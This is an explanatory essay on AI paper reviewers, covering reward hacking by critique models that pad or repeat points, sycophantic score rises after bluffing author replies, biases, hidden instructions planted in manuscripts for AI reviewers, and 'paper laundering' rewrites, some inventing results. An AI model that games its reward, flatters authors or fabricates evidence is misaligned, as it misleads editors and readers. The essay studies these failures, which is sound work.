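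The researchers then switched to $F_1$, which should discourage padding because it also counts precision. With extended training, the model began to repeat identical criticisms. The similarity reward rose unreasonably while the separate reward for the outcome fell. Repetition could raise $F_1$ by inflating precision. Suppose a person and a model each make four points, two of which match, so that precision, recall and $F_1$ are all 0.5. If the model adds eight copies of one matching point, and the judge counts each copy as a match, precision rises to 10/12 and $F_1$ to 0.63. In response, the researchers told the judge to check for repeated arguments first.

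Researchers use these same measures to compare AI reviews with human ones, so an AI paper reviewer trained on them could plausibly fail in the same way. REMOR-H, an AI paper reviewer, is a similar case because its reviews are long and redundant, although the evidence for this is its developers' own reading of them.

Some rewards may also suppress criticism. In *REM-CTX*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026) added rewards for agreeing with two texts supplied with the paper, a description of its figures and an assessment of its novelty, both written by other models. During training, the score for criticism tended to fall when the score for agreeing with the novelty assessment rose. Taechoyotin and Acuna infer that rewarding agreement made the model less critical. This is plausible, since a critical sentence that contradicts the assessment lowers the reward. But a correlation between two scores during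 training doesn't establish the cause, and the final model still had the highest overall quality score of the systems they compared, by their own measure.

Stronger optimisation might make an AI paper reviewer's criticism shallower, but this is still an inference. ReviewRL's training offers limited evidence against this, since the reviews grew longer at first and then levelled off, and their ratings for depth improved. But that training lasted only 15 steps, whereas the critique models began repeating themselves late in a long run. InternReviewer trained for much longer, with a length limit that prevents the crudest padding. Its training curves track only the components of the reward, so they could have kept rising while the criticisms became less accurate or less important.

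## Do AI reviewers tell people what they want to hear?

Suppose an AI reviewer has found the equation error in the paper about patients who return to hospital. The author replies that any expert can see the equation is right, but gives no reason. If the reviewer then withdraws the criticism and raises its score, it is being sycophantic, because its judgement has moved towards what the author wants without new evidence.

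Score inflation doesn't depend on what anyone wants. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, two models gave clear rejections and clear accepts almost the same average score, between 7.0 and 7.2, though nobody had pressed them to be kind. And a model that never notices the equation error has simply made a mistake. Telling people what they want to hear, inflating scores and missing errors can all lead to the same favourable review, so you can't tell from a single review which one caused it.

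### The same paper under different cues

A tester can isolate sycophancy by having a model review the same papers twice and changing only what the person asking seems to want:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(A_i^{+} - A_i^{-}\right)$$

$A_i^{+}$ is the score for paper $i$ when the person seems to hope for acceptance, and $A_i^{-}$ is the score when they seem to hope for rejection. Constant inflation and errors that the model makes both times cancel out in the difference $A_i^{+} - A_i^{-}$, because they affect both scores equally. The tester also needs repeat reviews under the same cue, to see how much the scores vary when the cue doesn't change.

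*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* uses this design with a different cue. The researchers took 150 submissions to ICLR 2027, changed only the section where authors declare their use of AI, and collected two reviews of each version from each AI reviewer. Declaring help with writing, code or research made no significant difference. Declaring that AI had done all the work lowered every reviewer's average score, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the largest drop when it gave only a rating. When it wrote a review first, the drop was 0.51, perhaps because writing the review made it rely more on the paper.

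Reputation has a similar effect. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 score 100 ICLR 2025 papers, and added a sentence about each paper's origin to the instructions. Scores rose by 0.25 points on average for papers attributed to a "world-leading lab" and fell by 0.72 for those attributed to a "lesser-known institution".

Both experiments show bias, since the papers were otherwise identical. But they don't show sycophancy, because a declaration of AI use or a laboratory's name doesn't indicate to the model which verdict anyone hopes for.

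### Reversed strengths and weaknesses

Two tasks in MMReview give the model false claims about a paper. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified into strengths, and the strengths into weaknesses, and then checked the rewriting by hand. The model being tested read the paper and, for example, a list of strengths that "reviewers believe this paper possesses", and judged how much of the list was true.

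The model chose one of five answers, from A (not at all, 0%) to E (completely, 100%), in steps of 25%. The results are mean absolute errors of up to 3.92, so presumably A counts as 0, E counts as 4, and A is always the right answer. An error of 3 would then mean that the model typically answered "mostly yes" to a reversed claim.

| Model (given text only) | Error on invented strengths | Error on invented weaknesses |
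|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 3.92 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.73 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.18 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.99 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.34 |

These were the largest models in the test, and all are long out of date. They accepted most of the invented praise and much less of the invented criticism. If they had been deferring to the reviewers, they should have accepted both about equally, so they probably favoured praise in general. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to accepting every claim it was given.

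The instructions may have encouraged this leaning. Gao and colleagues told every model that the author might be a first-year graduate student whose spirits it should not crush. They did not run the tasks without that warning, or without attributing the claims to reviewers, so their results can't show whether the leaning came from deference, the instruction to be kind, or misreading the paper.

"Not at all" may not always be the right answer either. In an example from the rewriting instructions, a reviewer doubts that a measure can be made smooth for long answers. The reversed version praises how the measure adapts to length and its "exciting potential" for longer outputs. A model that agrees with the reversed version has accepted a flattering description, but it hasn't clearly made a factual error.

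Some models may not have assessed the claims at all. Ten of the 21 had an error between 2.98 and 3.00 on the invented strengths, which suggests that they answered "mostly yes" nearly every time. The paper's format also affected Gemini's error on the invented strengths, which fell from 3.73 to 1.67 when it received page images instead of text, with the same claims and instructions.

### Asking for a particular verdict

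The wording of a request can make a review more or less favourable. In *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues (2025) collected 400 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, half accepted and half rejected. They had three small models (GPT-4o mini and two older versions of Gemini Flash) review each paper under a neutral request and again under a negative one. The negative request generally lowered the scores.

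However, the test explicitly told the models to recommend rejection and give a low score. A model that complied was following an order, so its score doesn't show what it would have concluded on its own. A better test of sycophancy would mention that the editor dislikes the paper and then ask for an honest opinion. Some authors have tried to exploit this tendency to follow instructions by hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, with results that vary by model.

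Asking an AI reviewer to take a general attitude can affect its verdicts almost as much as ordering it to reach a particular one. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) gave one model, gpt-oss-120b, several reviewing personalities and compared its verdicts with the decisions on 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions. With a neutral personality, the model matched 70.6% of the decisions. With a critical one it matched 53.6%, and with a permissive one 46.8%. Rejecting every paper would have matched 54.5%, and accepting every paper 45.5%. The critical reviewer must therefore have rejected nearly everything and the permissive one accepted nearly everything, so their verdicts depended almost entirely on the requested attitude rather than on the model's assessment of the papers.

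A suggested score has a weaker effect. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) used 98 pieces of health research that specialists at a British university had graded from 1 to 4. They asked older open-weight models to review each piece with a suggested score, or "anchor", of 1, then 2, 3 and 4. The models' final scores matched the suggestion 31.89% of the time. That is not much more than the 25% expected from a model that ignored the suggestions and always gave a paper the same score, since exactly one of the four suggestions would match.

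More worryingly, the reasons in the reviews changed along with the scores. When a suggestion raised a score that had been too low, the review usually gave more space to strengths and less to weaknesses. When a suggestion lowered a score that had been too high, the review contained less language about novelty and world-leading work. The suggestions were the specialists' own scores, so these changes were in the right direction. But if a model can adjust its reasons to fit a number, an editor shouldn't treat those reasons as independent support for the score.

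### Replies that add no evidence

Sycophancy could do the most direct harm in the exchange between authors and reviewers, because every author wants a higher score. Wang and colleagues tested for it on the same 100 papers, split equally among orals, spotlights, posters and rejections. They answered each AI review with a confident reply that disputed the criticisms but offered no new evidence.

Scores rose by 0.53 points on average (0.65 for GPT-5.1 and 0.42 for Gemini 2.5). Wang and colleagues report in one place that 81% of papers gained and in another that 89% did, but no score fell. Random variation between runs would have lowered some scores, so it can't explain the rise. The rise is also large enough to matter, since the average human scores for rejected papers and papers accepted as posters at ICLR 2026 were only 1.39 points apart.

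The experiment lacks some useful controls. Wang and colleagues don't report what happens when someone simply asks the model to look again, or when the author politely accepts the criticisms. Models may have learned from real conference reviews that scores tend to go up after a reply, whatever it contains. Some of the original criticisms were also probably wrong, in which case a second look should have raised the score. None of this fully justifies the higher scores, since rejected papers gained as much as those accepted for oral presentation. If every author bluffed, the ranking might hardly change, but an author who admitted a fault while the others bluffed would drop in the ranking.

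A good reviewer should still change its mind sometimes. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Fanous and colleagues, who classed AI systems' behaviour as sycophantic in 58% of cases when someone challenged their answers, but only 15% of the interactions ended with a correct answer replaced by an incorrect one. For reviewing, the useful measure is how much more a score rises after a reply with evidence than after a bluff. A model that never changed its scores would get zero on this measure, and so would one that raised them equally after every reply.

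Human reviewers seem to make this distinction to some extent. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) finds that evidence-backed clarifications were more likely to raise scores than vague defences. But authors with good evidence may also have better papers, so the replies may not explain the whole difference. A reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' scores also strongly predicted score changes. Reviewers may give in to their colleagues more readily than to authors.

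Sahu and colleagues tested substantive replies. A model playing the author answered the most serious criticisms, cited the reviews or related work, and could offer revisions such as releasing code. Afterwards, the AI reviewers matched the conference's decisions less well, with $F_1$ falling by 5 to 10 points for the three personalities tested. They became more lenient, accepting more papers that the conference had rejected and rejecting fewer that it had accepted. Sahu and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible cause, but it could also have been reasonable persuasion, since a promise to release code is a fair answer to a complaint about missing code.

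### How training on approval could cause it

Preference training gives models a reason to be agreeable. Suppose annotators compare answers to a question about a proof, which is hard to check. When two answers are equally agreeable, they choose the correct one 65% of the time. When two answers are equally correct, they choose the one that shares their own opinion 70% of the time. If a Bradley–Terry model treats these as separate advantages that add up, a wrong answer that agrees with the annotator beats a correct one that doesn't by

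$$\ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} - \ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} \approx 0.85 - 0.62 = 0.23$$

Training on this reward would favour the wrong answer, even though the annotators value correctness and never intended to reward flattery. The problem is worst where agreement is easy to see and correctness is hard to check, as is often the case in paper review.

Whether this leads to soft reviews depends on whose ratings the developer uses to train the model. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors prefer reviews that favour their paper, so a model trained on authors' ratings would learn to be lenient. Ratings from area chairs and other reviewers would probably encourage leniency much less.

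There is little evidence for this cause in AI reviewers. Wu and colleagues note that models working from a prompt alone tend to give overly positive and generic feedback, but they don't trace this to preference training. Preiss and Yang suggest that models may raise a score more easily than they lower one, because training to follow instructions often produces a positive style. Their own counts don't support this. Suggesting the specialists' score corrected 31 of 68 scores that had been too low and 38 of 82 that had been too high, or 46% in each direction. Neither paper compares the same model before and after preference training, which would test the idea directly.

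### Harsh reviewers and requests for rigour

Several of the newest models are not soft reviewers, so preference training doesn't always make reviewers soft. GPT-5 gave ICLR papers an average of 6.8 where people gave 4.3, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026). But in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 3.95 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 4.29. They rated 7% and 17% of the papers as a weak accept or better, well below ICLR's acceptance rate the year before. That study had no human scores for the same papers, but Guo compared Claude Opus 5.5 with human reviewers on the same papers and found it much harsher. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* also found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated papers chosen for oral presentation lower than people did.

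This is good evidence that AI reviewers are not always generous. It is weaker evidence against sycophancy, which concerns how much a score changes rather than how high it is initially. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was strict but still lowered its scores significantly when a paper's authors declared that an AI agent had run the experiments.

A reviewer can also please by being harsh. An editor who asks for a rigorous review may take a low score as a sign of rigour, and it is much easier to lower a score than to find a real fault. Even in their neutral prompt, Bonifazi and colleagues told their models to act as rigorous reviewers for a leading conference. The two Gemini models then gave average scores between 4.4 and 4.9, compared with 5.4 to 5.7 from people. But in 15 of 24 comparisons, one for each model at each year's conference, the models' scores for accepted and rejected papers did not differ significantly,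 whereas the human scores always did. With only 25 accepted and 25 rejected papers in each comparison, a real difference could easily go undetected. Still, these models were clearly better at giving low scores than at identifying weak papers. Qin and colleagues similarly found that the instructions that brought a model's average score closest to the human average also made its ranking less like the human ranking.

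An editor may ask for a higher standard, and a model can reasonably reject a sound paper with a modest result in response. It would be sycophantic for the model to report an equation error that it would not otherwise have believed was there. Telling these apart would require checking whether the extra criticisms in a strict review are true, as the scientists did for the *Nature*-family papers. None of these experiments on prompts included such a check.

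The prompt doesn't fully explain why AI reviewers are so strict, though. Haiku and Gemini 3.8 Flash filled in the same form for the same 150 papers, and their average scores were more than four points apart. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed just as strict when Guo told it ICLR's acceptance rate, so it evidently doesn't adjust its standards to every hint. We don't know whether it would stay as strict when a confident author replies, because the experiments with replies used older models.

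## Can a paper be written to please an AI reviewer without better science?

Authors can also try to influence an AI reviewer before it sees the paper. Suppose the team behind the hospital software asks a model for a practice review. The model gives the paper a 5 and complains that its contribution is unclear and its evaluation thin. The team could run more experiments. It could also give the complaints to a chatbot, ask for a rewrite that will score higher, and have the model review the result. Hatzel and colleagues write this loop as

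$$s^{i+1} = \mu\left(s^i,\; f(\mathcal{M}', \rho', s^i)\right)$$

Here $s^i$ is the paper after $i$ rounds, $f$ is the review that model $\mathcal{M}'$ writes when given the prompt $\rho'$, and $\mu$ is the edit that follows. When a model does the editing, nothing in the loop runs an experiment or checks a proof. A higher score could come from a clearer explanation, unsupported claims, or luck, since a model may score the same paper differently the second time.

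### Paper laundering

Baumann and colleagues use "paper laundering" to mean automated rewriting that raises an AI reviewer's score without improving the science. They took 60 random ICLR 2026 papers and gave a model each paper's source text and an AI review of it. The model rewrote the whole paper in a single pass for about 25 cents. They tested all 24 combinations of two rewriting models, three reviewing models and four prompts.

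Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every combination. Rewrites by GPT-5.4 raised scores more than those by GPT-5.1, and the GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. The researchers don't describe a control in which the models reviewed the unedited papers again. This matters little for the average because they chose the papers at random, so luck should have lowered about as many scores as it raised.

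The edits may not have been only cosmetic, although Baumann and colleagues call them that. The researchers prompted the model to add missing comparisons and methodological details, deepen the analysis of the experiments and aim for a score of 10. In one prompt, they also asked for wording that would steer an AI reviewer towards a favourable verdict. They then read five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts, but one paper had gained a section of invented accuracy figures and another a theorem with no proof.

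The 0.45 points may therefore combine two failures that the experiment doesn't separate. An AI reviewer may be swayed by style, such as a confident abstract, or it may fail to detect invented figures, which a human reviewer might also miss. Conferences generally reject papers that contain hidden instructions to AI reviewers, but authors may openly use a model to improve their writing. Laundering can therefore stay within current policies as long as it doesn't invent anything.

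The rewritten papers also became more alike. The average similarity between the abstracts and introductions of different papers rose 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529. Baumann and colleagues fear that widespread laundering would push scientific writing towards whatever style AI reviewers reward. That could happen, but a model that rewrites many papers will leave traces of its own style in all of them, whatever reviewers reward. To show that the papers were converging on the style reviewers reward, the researchers would have needed to compare them with papers the same model had rewritten for some other purpose.

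### Ten rounds of editing

Hatzel and colleagues ran the loop for ten rounds on their 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review. Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small open-weight model, wrote the reviews and proposed the edits. It also acted as a critic that could block an edit, leaving the paper unchanged for that round.

The researchers tried three sets of editing instructions. The strictest allowed only superficial changes, such as rewording, clarifying and reordering. The default instructions followed the prompt by Baumann and colleagues but left out parts that might lead to substantive changes. The adversarial instructions allowed anything that might get the paper accepted, including invented results. As a baseline, the model reviewed each unedited paper ten more times.

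| Editing instructions | Score rose | Score stayed the same | Score fell | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 45% | 28% | −0.03 |
| Default | 31% | 44% | 25% | 0.07 |
| Adversarial | 36% | 36% | 28% | 0.10 |
| Superficial edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% | 0.20 |

The effect size is Cohen's $d$, here the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the changes. By convention, 0.2 is small.

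After superficial editing, 36% of papers received higher scores, but 27% did so without any editing because the AI reviewer is so inconsistent. Editing therefore increased the share of papers whose scores rose by about nine percentage points, and reduced the share whose scores fell by about six. The effect was larger among papers that the conference had rejected, where 42% of scores rose after editing and 19% fell.

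The default instructions had a tiny effect, which was not significant by the researchers' standard. The p-value was 0.012, which would pass the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers required a value below 0.001. A strict standard is reasonable when a study runs twelve tests.

Letting the model cheat helped surprisingly little. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that safety training discouraged the model from inventing evidence, or that its additions made the papers inconsistent. Safety training can't be the whole explanation, because the model's most common edit under these instructions was to describe experiments that nobody had run. Inconsistency is more plausible, since an experiment that appears in the methods but not in the results gives the reviewer something new to criticise. The published percentages for the adversarial run fit a total of 660 rather than 984, so it may also have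 covered fewer papers.

### Why the two experiments may differ

The default instructions came from the prompt that had raised scores by 0.45 points, but they no longer asked for added content. They may have failed for that reason, if added content produced the original gain. Added content is unlikely to be the full explanation, though, because within the ten-round experiment, superficial edits did better than the default ones, and invented experiments did worse than superficial edits.

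The models and editing methods also differed. In the laundering experiment, GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 rewrote the whole paper at once, whereas Qwen made one type of edit per round and could block its own changes. Scoring may also have mattered. The reviewers in the laundering experiment could give scores such as 6.3, which would register a slight improvement. Qwen scored in half-point steps on a five-point scale and changed its score for 55% of unedited papers, so noise could easily hide a small improvement.

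### Six kinds of rhetoric

Neither experiment isolates what the reviewers were responding to. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested six rhetorical features separately, using 120 ICLR 2026 papers spread evenly over the range of human scores. For each feature, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote every paper in two opposite directions, with instructions to preserve the methods, results and meaning. Five models then reviewed the originals and the rewrites. With some further combinations, the study covered 4,200 manuscripts and cost about $29,000.

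| Feature | "Positive" version | Average change | "Negative" version | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Stresses the reported comparisons | +0.29 | Plays down any advantage | −0.30 |
| Novelty | Makes claims assertively | +0.19 | Makes claims cautiously | −0.35 |
| Scope | Frames the work broadly | +0.14 | Ties it to the settings tested | −0.29 |
| Contributions | Lists and signposts them | +0.19 | Weaves them into the text | +0.05 |
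| Technical language | More formal | +0.14 | Plainer | +0.03 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | More sophisticated | +0.02 | Simpler | +0.01 |

How a paper presented its evidence, novelty and scope mattered most. For novelty and scope, cautious wording lowered ratings more than bold wording raised them. A paper was 13 percentage points more likely to be rated 6 or higher when it stressed its evidence than when it played it down.

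Changes in the overall rating tracked changes in the marks for contribution and soundness more closely than changes in the mark for presentation. The models apparently treated the rhetoric as a sign of scientific merit. A stricter prompt, with an instruction not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment, lowered the average rating by 1.36 points but did not consistently make the models less sensitive to rhetoric.

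The rewriting model made a large difference. When Opus 4.8 applied all six positive changes together, ratings under the standard prompt rose by an average of 0.29 points, compared with 0.02 when GPT-5.5 followed the same instructions. This supports the idea that the laundering experiment had a larger effect partly because it used stronger rewriters.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the review step in the loop helps. After one rewrite, the model either rewrote the paper again immediately or read a review before rewriting it. Reading the review gave slightly worse results on average, for both rewriting models and both review prompts. However, the rewriting model wrote the review itself, and a different model usually gave the final score. An author who knew which model would review the paper might learn more from that model's comments. Even so, general polishing may account for much of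 the loop's effect.

These results depend on the rewrites leaving the science unchanged. A program checked that citations, equations and code stayed intact, but only the instructions guarded against changes in the meaning of the prose. A rewrite that drew attention to an important comparison could also have helped a reviewer understand the paper.

### Regression to the mean

Li and colleagues found that papers with low initial AI scores tended to rise after rewriting, while those with high scores tended to fall. This might seem to show that rewriting rescues weak papers and spoils strong ones. But a paper with a very low score has probably been unlucky as well as weak, and its luck is unlikely to be as bad the second time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If $A$ is the first score, $\mu$ is the model's average score and $r$ is the correlation between two reviews of the same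 paper, the expected change with no edits at all is

$$-(1-r)(A-\mu)$$

GPT-5.5 gave an average score of about 5.4 as a reviewer. When it also did the rewriting, papers that first scored between 1 and 3 rose by an average of 0.71 points after positive rewrites and 0.58 after negative ones. If those papers started at 2 and repeat reviews had a correlation of 0.81, regression to the mean alone would raise their scores by 0.65. That correlation is plausible, because repeat reviews by other recent models have correlated at least that well.

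Rewriting of any kind might still help weak papers, which would also explain why rewrites in both directions raised their scores. Grouping the papers by human score helps test this, because human scores don't share the random error in the AI reviewer's scores. After the combined rewrites, the average change ranged from +1.42 for papers with the lowest AI scores to −0.88 for those with the highest. Across the three main groups of human scores, it ranged only from +0.28 to +0.10. A real effect would also look weaker when papers are grouped by human score, because AI and human scores agree imperfectly, but probably not this much weaker. Most of the pattern is therefore probably regression to the mean. Li and colleagues say only that regression and the limits of the scale may partly explain it.

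Regression to the mean doesn't affect the comparison between positive and negative rewrites, because both versions share the same original score and any luck in that score cancels out. It also doesn't explain the larger gains for rejected papers in the ten-round experiment, because the scores of unedited rejected papers did not rise.

### Confidence and hedging

*Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, October 2026) looked more closely at confident writing. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half accepted and half rejected. One version used more words that express certainty, such as "clearly", and another used more hedges, such as "may" and "appears". Two others imitated the English of native and non-native speakers, without introducing grammatical mistakes. Six models then reviewed each version.

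Differences between native and non-native English had no significant effect on the overall rating. Differences in confidence did, for all six models:

| AI reviewer | Original | Confident version | Hedged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
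| GLM-4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six models gave the confident version a higher average score than the hedged one, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated it significantly above the original. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6, so the experiment mainly tests very heavy hedging. In a follow-up with three of the models, adding hedges to the confident papers lowered their scores every time, while removing the words of certainty made a significant difference only for Claude. Excessive hedging is therefore likely to hurt a paper's score more than a confident tone helps it.

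The comparison with the originals is complicated because the rewriting instructions also told Opus to delete every mention of an appendix. Reviewers never saw the appendices, but a reviewer of the original might have given credit for the extra evidence they were said to contain, which could explain why Gemini scored both rewrites so much lower. This doesn't affect the comparison between the confident and hedged versions, because neither mentions an appendix.

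Baumann and colleagues found that their laundering rewrites added 52 hedging words per paper and removed only 29. If hedging lowers scores, something else in the rewrites probably caused the rise in scores.

All six models gave the confident version higher marks for soundness and evidence than the hedged one, although the evidence was the same in both. A reviewer has some reason to take hedges seriously, since authors usually know where their evidence is weak, but scoring this way would give careful authors lower marks for being candid.

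### Agreement does not rule out bias

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also measured how well three of the models agreed with human reviewers. Their alignment score is 1 minus the mean absolute error, with all ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882, while a human reviewer tested against the same paper's other reviewers scored 0.835. Like other measures of distance, the alignment score favours middling ratings.

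Yet Claude's scores were also the most skewed towards confident writing. It scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the hedged version higher for 6%. At an acceptance threshold of 4.5, it would have accepted 21% of papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version.

These results are compatible because the alignment score measures how close the model came to reviewers on papers as written, not how its scores would change if the papers were written differently. Claude's scores for the two versions differed by about 0.4 points on average, which could move many borderline papers across the threshold without changing alignment much. If human reviewers share some of the preference for confidence, training a model to match them could reinforce it.

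### Writers trained or selected on an AI reviewer's scores

A developer can also train the system that writes the paper to match the reviewer's preferences. *CycleResearcher* (2024), an early example, paired a writing model with CycleReviewer, a model trained to evaluate papers. The writing model proposed hypotheses, designed experiments and wrote papers, which CycleReviewer scored. The developers turned the scores into preference data, trained the models on it and repeated the process. Running the experiments was outside the scope of the work.

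A simple model shows why that omission matters. Suppose an AI reviewer's score is the sum of three independent parts:

$$A = Q + W + e$$

$Q$ is the quality of the science, $W$ is the effect of the writing on the reviewer, and $e$ is luck. If all three follow bell curves, the papers that score $d$ points above average have science that is better than average by

$$d \times \frac{\text{var}(Q)}{\text{var}(Q) + \text{var}(W) + \text{var}(e)}$$

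If the three parts vary equally, a paper that scores three points above average gets one of those points from its science. When the candidates are rewrites of the same paper with the same results, $Q$ doesn't vary, and choosing the highest score selects only for writing and luck. CycleResearcher was between these two cases, because its ideas and designs could get better, but without experiments no paper could score higher because of real results.

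*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, writes and runs code for experiments, analyses the data and writes the paper. An automated reviewer then scores the manuscript. According to The Brighter Side of News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation*, this reviewer performed about as well as people on past ICLR papers.

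BestHub's *Can AI Fully Automate Scientific Research?* reports that manuscripts scored higher when the system had more computing time to search, even with the same underlying model. A longer search might find better experiments, or it might just give the system more chances to produce something the reviewer scores highly. We can't tell which from the reviewer's score alone. A developer who kept whichever design scored highest would be selecting for the reviewer's preferences, even without training on them.

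The team also submitted three of the system's papers to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop for deep-learning research that had produced disappointing results. BestHub reports that the reviewers knew some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper, whose negative result suited the theme, received an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's threshold. None of the three reached the standard of ICLR's main conference. The team had agreed beforehand to withdraw the papers after review.

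It was impressive for a fully AI-generated paper to pass, but the workshop's standard for acceptance was fairly low. AcademicJobs' *AI Research Automation* gives the acceptance rate as 70%, so about two out of three average submissions would have been accepted. People also chose which papers to submit, based on fit with the theme, working code and correct formatting. Three hand-picked papers can't show whether the automated reviewer's scores predict human ones. Testing that would require human reviews of a wider range of the system's papers, including some to which the automated reviewer gave low scores.

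### Is clearer writing a real improvement?

Revising a paper until its reviewers understand it is arguably legitimate, because readers benefit from clear writing and conferences ask reviewers to assess presentation. In the ten-round experiment, most of the superficial edits clarified or reorganised the text, and Hatzel and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether the higher scores reflect gaming or better papers.

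Human reviewers also respond to style. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite two studies of this. In an experiment, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues found preliminary evidence that reviewers rate an abstract lower when its English seems non-native, even if the content is identical. Sayegh and colleagues found a modest link between writing style and reviewers' recommendations in a simulated review. The six AI reviewers showed no significant preference for native English in their overall ratings, so they may be fairer than people on this point.

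The reply is a good defence of some edits, but not of inventing an experiment. It also fits the rhetoric study's results poorly. If the models had been rewarding clarity, simpler sentences should have helped and the presentation mark should have moved with the overall rating, but neither happened. The gains came mainly from emphasising evidence and claiming novelty more boldly.

Baumann and colleagues add that a trick that works on one human reviewer doesn't work on the others, whereas the same low-effort rewrite raised scores from several models. This is a reasonable worry, but they didn't show the rewrites to people, and bold claims might sway a whole panel of human reviewers too.

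### Giving both versions to human reviewers

A direct test would give human reviewers the original of each paper or its rewrite, at random and without telling them which. No one should review both, because the first reading would affect the second. AI reviewers would score the same versions. The useful quantity is the difference between the two gains:

$$G = (\bar{A}_{\text{new}} - \bar{A}_{\text{old}}) - (\bar{H}_{\text{new}} - \bar{H}_{\text{old}})$$

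The bars denote averages over all the papers, with AI and human scores on a common scale. If the rewrites raised AI scores but not human ones, $G$ would be positive. That would be strong evidence of gaming, because the AI reviewers would be responding to something that people either ignore or see through. If human scores fell while AI scores rose, following the AI reviewer's advice would make the paper worse in human readers' judgement.

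If AI and human reviewers' scores rose equally, AI reviewers would be no easier to please than people. But the papers might still be no better, since the same rhetoric could have swayed both groups. To find out, the researchers would also need to have experts check any new claims and test whether readers understood the rewritten papers more accurately.

Hatzel and colleagues call human review of the edited papers the best experiment, but also virtually impossible to run. A real conference could hardly review every paper in two versions, but recruited reviewers could. Qin and colleagues found that two ICLR reviewers of the same paper differ by 1.40 points on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.75 for the difference between them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a human gain of 0.45 points, the size of the laundering effect, a study with one reviewer per version would need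 about

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 1.75}{0.45}\right)^2 \approx 119$$

papers, or 238 reviews. The 2.8 combines the usual 5% significance level with the 80% chance of detection. If people turned out to be indifferent to the rewrites, a study of this size would show that their true average gain was probably below about 0.3 points. Detecting a gain of 0.2 would take about 600 papers.
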